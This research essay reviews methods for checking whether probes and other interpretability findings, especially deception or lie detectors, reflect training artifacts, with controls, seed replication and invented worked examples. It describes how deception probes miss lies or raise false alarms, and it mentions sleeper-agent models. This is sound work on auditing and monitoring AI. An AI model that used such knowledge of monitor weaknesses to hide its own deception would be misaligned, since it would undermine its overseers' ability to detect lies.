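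A by-product stops being useful when its connection with the behaviour changes. Suppose a probe detects only a trace of narrow fine-tuning. These invented numbers show how often the trace might appear:

| Where the probe is used | When the model deceives | When the model is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Test models | 98% | 2% |
| Model that became deceptive during broad training | 10% | 2% |
| Model with harmless narrow fine-tuning | 98% | 60% |

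The left column of numbers is the probe's detection rate, and the right is its false alarm rate. In the second row, the probe misses nine out of ten deceptive responses because broad training rarely leaves the trace. In the third, it flags most honest responses as deceptive because a developer has specialised the model for a harmless task, such as answering questions about one company's products.

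An auditor can measure a probe's false alarm rate fairly well by running the probe on a large sample of the deployed model's ordinary work, most of which is presumably honest. The detection rate is much harder to measure without known examples of the model deceiving someone. The auditor has to estimate it using test models fine-tuned to misbehave, where the by-product of fine-tuning is most likely to be misleading.

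## How to check that a finding is not an artifact of training

An auditor in this position can still learn a lot about what a probe detects, because most of the useful checks need only the finished model. Some take minutes. Researchers have published nearly all of them, though rarely as ways to rule out training artifacts. Running the easiest checks first makes sense because a claim that fails one doesn't need a harder check. That order is an inference from the published work, and nobody has tested the procedure as a whole.

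### Writing down the claim and its rival

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs. It proposes that researchers begin by stating which behaviour they want to explain, on which inputs, what kinds of explanation they would accept, and how they will measure success. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to find hypotheses rather than test them.

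To check for artifacts of training, the researcher should also write down a rival explanation based on the model's training history, specific enough to predict a different result (this step is an inference). Saying only that a lie-detection probe might be an artifact is too vague to test. A more specific explanation is that the probe detects subjects the model learned late, which predicts that it will mislabel lies about subjects learned early.

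One way to find rival explanations for a finding is to tabulate the labels against everything known about the items, including how common they are, when the model learned them, and which prompt came before them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the training data for several published lie detectors, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) predicts the label perfectly. A probe fitted to such data could succeed without detecting lies.

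### Shuffled labels and control tasks

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels, fit the probe again, and confirm that it does no better than guessing on held-out items. If it does better, information has probably leaked from the training items to the test items. *Refit the Probe* (2026) ran this check with ten shuffles across three model seeds. On a task with two equally common answers, the average accuracy of the probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%.

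Shuffling every label separately doesn't show how much a probe can memorise, because nothing it memorises helps with new items. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a harder control. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that it kept wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag:

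| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, since the same probe could learn almost any tags. Measuring selectivity also changed which layer looked better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer.

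Low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe is at fault. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on a similar control task, only about 20 points below its score for real parts of speech. Other tests, however, had suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that activations contain no information about the control labels. An activation that identifies the word does contain such information, because the word determines the control label.

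Neither control helps much to rule out training history, because random tags are unrelated to it. A better control is designed to test a specific rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would make a patch succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well by detecting position alone. To test this, the experimenters shuffled the real labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

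The same idea applies to recency, though no published study seems to have tried it. In the invented example of truth and timing, the probe that used only timing scored 90% and had a selectivity of 40 points against ordinary shuffled labels. If the researcher shuffles labels only among statements learned in the same period, 90% of the late statements are still labelled true. The timing probe therefore scores 90% on the control too, and its selectivity is zero.

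A probe with a selectivity of zero may still detect truth rather than timing. If it is right 90% of the time, the control probe could reach the same accuracy by using timing. To determine which one the probe detects, the researcher needs test items on which truth and timing predict different labels.

### Untrained models and random directions

Before collecting new items, the researcher can run the whole analysis on copies of the model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a significance test. If the trained model scores $T$, and $B$ randomised copies score $T_1$ to $T_B$, then

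$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \left|\{b : T_b \ge T\}\right|}{B + 1}$$

where the numerator is one more than the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained model. Twenty copies are enough for a result below the usual threshold of 0.05, since $1/21 \approx 0.048$.

The paper applied this test to BERT, using 100 randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing in every layer, but they did not do significantly better on BERT than on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers.

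BERT's other layers still contain information about parts of speech. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so much of this information survives a pass through random layers. The result on film reviews probably has a similar explanation. The experimenters averaged the activations over each review, and an average of word vectors still partly records which words occurred. A probe can therefore learn that "awful" indicates a negative review, even if the network has learned nothing about opinions.

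If a probe decodes a property as well from an untrained model as from the trained one, its success is not evidence that training produced the structure or that the model computes the property in its layers. The property is still decodable, but the comparison does not show whether the trained model uses it, because a trained model can use information that a random one only passes along.

The choice of what to randomise matters too. In a test on place locations, the paper kept Pythia-160M's trained token vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained model's later layers stayed clearly above that. This suggests that the trained layers add to location information already partly present in the token vectors.

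Random directions provide a similar baseline for a direction found in a trained model. A researcher who tried many candidates and kept the best should compare it with the best of equally many random directions, not the average one. For Anthropic's sleeper agents, the best of 1,000 random directions scored close to the chosen one, which makes the chosen direction's score much less striking. SAEs with random encoders or decoders provide the same kind of baseline for dictionaries.

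The paper also suggests randomly rotating the activations. This is useful for testing claims about single neurons or coordinates, such as the outliers that Adam produces. It can't test an ordinary linear probe, because refitting the probe rotates its weights to match, and its score stays the same.

### Matched and crossed test items

A researcher can match items, so that those in both classes have similar frequencies or were learned at similar times, or cross them, so that every combination of label and rival property appears equally often. Crossing is better when the researcher can write or choose the items freely, because it shows what the probe does when the two explanations predict different results.

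von Klinski and colleagues tested eight published probes for truth, lies or deception in this way. They had three language models answer questions as themselves and as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as its usual assistant character. To stop probes from relying on the system prompt, they then placed the true and the false answer after the same prompt, the one that described the character. Many of the probes failed, particularly in this version.

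To find out why, they built three test sets in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it:

| What the probe might track | How the test separates it from truth |
|---|---|
| How likely the answer is | Examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model expects another wrong one |
| What the character believes | The prompt says that a character privately believes 7 × 6 = 13 |
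| Whether the answer follows instructions | The wrong answer uses the requested brackets and the right one doesn't |

Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed all three after being trained on simple facts, including answers that conflicted with instructions. None of these tests concerns training history, but a researcher could build similar ones for frequency and recency.

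Some properties, such as the length of an activation vector, are hard to cross because researchers can't choose them freely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues handled this by dividing the range of each of six activation statistics into bins and keeping equal numbers of early and late aliases in every combination of bins. With 15 bins per statistic there are $15^6$, or about 11 million, combinations, but only about 12,800 activations were available for training the probe. Matching of this kind can discard a lot of data, and a probe trained on less data usually performs worse, so their comparison with random subsets of the same size is essential.

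The main objection to matching is that it can also remove real signal. Suppose lying makes activations longer. Matching on length then keeps mostly lies with unusually short activations and honest answers with unusually long ones, so it discards the cases where the evidence of lying is clearest. A probe that fails on the matched data may still have been detecting lies in the original data.

This objection doesn't apply equally to every property. A word's frequency in the training data and the date when the model learned a fact are fixed before the model writes its answer, so lying can't cause them. Matching on them is fairly safe if the groups overlap enough. Activation length and confidence could be effects of lying. For those, the researcher should report the score with and without matching, and treat a drop as ambiguous. A score that stays high after matching is good evidence in either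 case. (The distinction is standard in causal inference, but applying it to these probes is an inference.)

### Repeating the analysis with new seeds

The next step is to refit the tool, because this leaves the model unchanged. For SAEs, this means training several with different seeds, since many features found with one seed do not appear with another. Logistic regression with the usual L2 penalty has only one best solution, so changing the seed has almost no effect, and the researcher should instead change which examples it trains on.

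Other settings of the tool can matter as much as the seed. *Learning to Read Out* fitted 21 dictionaries to the output embeddings of Pythia models. In 20 of them, the main reorganisation fell in the same early window of training, and in the other it fell in the window next to it. But the method did not reliably show how features develop. In Pythia-1B, the main dictionary classed 24% of features as fading early, while a dictionary fitted only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards classed only 0.02% that way.

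Testing a finding on new model seeds takes far more compute, unless somebody has already trained the models. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released the 25 BERT models that Chen and colleagues later compared. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new runs to the original one for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with 154 checkpoints per run.

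These suites show how misleading a single run can be. Sellam and colleagues trained small classifiers on the frozen activations of each BERT to identify whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy hardly varied (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the correlation between the classifiers' gender bias and real employment statistics ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, depending largely on the BERT used. A researcher with only one BERT could therefore have reported almost no bias or a strong one.

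They also recommend the Multi-Bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling both the models and the test items. Resampling only one of the two can make a result look more certain than it is. When they compared two ways of reducing the bias, the p-value was 0.005 if they resampled only the models, 0.053 if they resampled only the items, and 0.132 if they resampled both.

Researchers should look at the runs individually before averaging them. Two of the ten largest PolyPythias had sudden jumps in loss and ended up with unusually low accuracy. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) left out one seed of a public suite of GPT-2 models because of a known problem with one of its models. Excluding a failed run is reasonable if the researcher reports the exclusion and decides on it before seeing whether the finding holds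 in that run.

Comparing models trained with different seeds can also narrow a claim without refuting it. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, using nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in nearly every run, but their location in the model varied. A claim about when they appear would probably hold for a new seed, but a claim about where they appear probably would not. Trott measured only which tokens the heads attend to, so the study can't show whether they serve the same function in each model.

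### Why agreement across seeds is not enough

Suppose the measured strength of a feature in run $s$ is

$$m_s = \mu + b + \epsilon_s$$

where $\mu$ is the strength that the task itself would produce, $b$ is a bias from the data or training recipe, and $\epsilon_s$ is random variation between runs. Take invented values of 0.60 for $\mu$, 0.20 for $b$, and 0.05 for the standard deviation of $\epsilon_s$. The average over 25 runs will be close to 0.80, with a standard error of only 0.01. More runs make the estimate more precise, but it stays 0.20 too high.

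All the PolyPythias share their text, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, so any effects of these are part of $b$. Van der Wal and colleagues found a possible example when they measured how far the directions used by probes moved between checkpoints. The movement followed much the same curve at every model size. It roughly tracked the learning rate, peaking near the end of warmup and then declining. Agreement between the runs can't show whether the schedule caused the peak or just coincided with it.

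Comparing model families rules out some causes that models within one family share. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) includes two 7-billion-parameter models from the open project LLM360, one trained mainly on natural language and the other with more emphasis on code. A feature found in both is unlikely to be an artifact of one text collection. If the feature appears in only one, the result is harder to interpret, because families usually differ in several ways at once.

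### Checkpoints and retraining

Researchers should compare checkpoints from different runs at the same stage of the learning-rate schedule, because step 50,000 may be halfway through the decay in one run and well before it in another. They should also say whether each model is a raw checkpoint, an annealed one or an average of several checkpoints, and repeat the analysis on all three where possible.

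When a model appears to learn something also depends on how learning is measured. *Learning to Read Out* found that by step 512, a linear probe on Pythia-6.9B's last activation could almost always tell whether a sentence needed a singular or plural verb, while the model itself still chose between the two forms at chance. Probes on the prompt's tokens and on random numbers also stayed near chance, which rules out the simplest explanations for the probe's success. Dating this ability from the model's answers would therefore put it too late, because the output matrix did not yet turn the information in the activation into correct answers.

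The paper followed this up by retraining, which is the only check that can establish what a particular training factor causes. The experimenters trained small models, with 31 million weights, from the same initial weights on the same data in the same order. Three runs differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix:

| Learning rate of the output matrix | Typical step at which its features peaked |
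|---|---|
| A quarter of normal | 128 |
| Normal | 64 |
| Four times normal | 32 |

The experimenters fitted three dictionaries to each model, and all three gave the same step. A fourth run halved the warmup and left the peak where it was. The final losses of all four runs were within 0.06 nats of each other, so the comparison comes close to changing a model's history while keeping its performance the same. But the experimenters trained each model only once. The models are also so small that the output matrix holds about 42% of the weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B.

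Training an existing model further on altered data can take less compute than training a new one. Sellam and colleagues trained each of their 25 BERTs for another 50,000 steps on text with gendered pronouns randomly swapped. The average bias correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Training 25 new models from scratch on the altered text took 40 times as many steps per model and lowered the correlation to 0.19, which was not significantly lower than 0.26. The new models were also trained with fewer hidden words per sequence, so the text wasn't the only difference.

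### What each claim needs

The minimum standards below are inferences from these checks and from the experiments on interventions:

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable from these activations | Success on held-out items, control labels that fail, and test items crossed with the main rivals |
| Training produced the structure | A clear gain over untrained models, including ones that keep the trained token vectors |
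| The property is used by the model | Swaps that change the output as predicted, on crossed items, with random directions of the same size for comparison |
| Models trained this way have the structure | Several model seeds, with every failed run reported |
| A particular training factor caused it | Retraining or forking with only that factor changed and behaviour matched |
| The probe would detect this in another model | Success, without refitting to labelled lies, on models that acquired the behaviour in different ways, and a measured false alarm rate on the new model |

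Ablation alone isn't enough to tell whether a network uses a unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input $X$, which is 0 or 1, into two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting $A$ to zero never changes the output, because $B$ still holds the value of $X$, and the reverse is true for $B$. A researcher who ablated the units one at a time would therefore conclude that the network uses neither. Setting $A$ to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1, which shows that the network uses $A$.

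Other directions can likewise still encode a property after one is ablated, and *Refit the Probe* notes in its subtitle that single-direction ablation "is not a necessity test". Fitting a new probe to the ablated activations shows whether the property can still be decoded.

### An invented deception probe

In this invented example, a researcher fine-tunes a model in two stages so that it lies about some subjects, then fits a probe to separate 1,000 lies from 1,000 honest answers. The probe classifies 93% of held-out answers correctly, and the researcher wants to claim that it detects deception.

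The rival explanation is that the probe detects subjects learned late in training. Of the lies, 900 concern late subjects, and 900 of the honest answers concern early ones. The probe is right about 96% of these 1,800 answers, which make up 90% of the test set, and 66% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is $0.9 \times 96 + 0.1 \times 66 = 93\%$. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of honesty and timing, its accuracy would be $(96 + 66)/2 = 81\%$.

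| Check | Invented result | What the researcher can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 50% | The score doesn't come from a leak between training and test items |
| Untrained model | 61% | The wording of the answers explains only part of the score |
| Items crossed with timing | 81% | The probe responds to lying, but also to timing |
| New probes fitted to ten crossed samples | 82–86%, average 84% | Lies are decodable in this model without help from timing |
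| Swaps along the new direction | 40% of lies become honest, against 3% for random directions | The model uses the direction for some of its lies |
| Fine-tuning repeated with five seeds | 85%, 84%, 83%, 86% and 62% | This usually holds in models fine-tuned this way |
| Raw and averaged checkpoints | 84% and 83% | Averaging doesn't explain it |
| Retraining on honest answers about the same subjects, in the same style | False alarms rise from 16% to 38% | The probe also responds to narrow fine-tuning |

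The model from the fifth seed lies as often as the others but may represent its lies differently. An auditor who had only that model would have missed most of the evidence.

After these checks, the researcher can claim that lies are usually decodable in models fine-tuned with this recipe, and that the original model partly uses the direction. There is no evidence yet that the probe would catch lies in a deployed model. Suppose the deployed model had also been through narrow but harmless fine-tuning, and 100 of its 10,000 answers were lies. Even if the probe still caught 84 of them, it would also flag about 3,760 honest answers.

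### Cost and access

Most of the procedure doesn't involve retraining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that several of its controls take one pass through the model or less, and that researchers can reuse saved activations to estimate uncertainty. Nobody is likely to train a frontier model 25 times to check a probe, since even a BERT-sized run took Sellam and colleagues four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips. But developers can repeat the fine-tuning of a test model, or fork a run near its end, with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

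Small models can stand in for large ones to some extent. In the PolyPythias, the accuracy of probes for seven linguistic properties followed nearly the same course at every model size, with an average correlation of 0.99. This is encouraging for basic grammar, but it is weak evidence about deception in models thousands of times larger, which may have abilities that these models lack.

Some claims can also be checked without training new models. Trott considers the objection that interpretability may aim to describe individual models rather than models in general. An auditor who only wants to know whether one deployed model uses a certain direction can rely on crossed items and swaps, without training models from other seeds. But an auditor who fits or validates the probe on other models, as deception audits generally require, still needs those seeds.

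The more serious obstacle is the lack of access to private seeds and checkpoints. Trott replies that generalisation is no less important for being difficult to study, and recommends open suites such as Pythia and OLMo 2. Outsiders can use these to test a method, but not to determine whether a finding about a closed model is an artifact of that model's training.

The checks outsiders can run depend on what the developer releases. With only a chat interface, they can't examine activations. With the weights, they can run every check up to and including new tool seeds, along with ablations and swaps, but they must estimate word frequencies from public text and often guess when the model learned something. With public checkpoints and training data, as for Pythia and the OLMo models, they can measure frequency and order directly and fork a training run. For later stages, *Tracing the Representation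 Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) used public checkpoints from every post-training stage of Tülu 3.1, an instruction-following model built on Llama.

For a closed model, a developer who wants others to trust a probe would have to disclose at least the following. This list is inferred from the checks and isn't an existing standard:

- the order of the training stages, and what each one contained
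- how often the subjects in the probe's test set appeared in training, and when
- the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, and the checkpoints and weights behind any average
- activations or checkpoints from before and after the fine-tuning under study
- how the probe's training examples were made, and every version of the probe that the developer tried
- results from repeated fine-tuning runs, including the ones where the probe failed

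Much of this checking wouldn't require publishing the data or the weights. A developer could count how often 500 named subjects appear in its training text and give an auditor only the counts, or run the auditor's code on private checkpoints and return the scores. The auditor would then have to trust that the developer had run the right code on the right checkpoints, unless a third party with access could confirm it.
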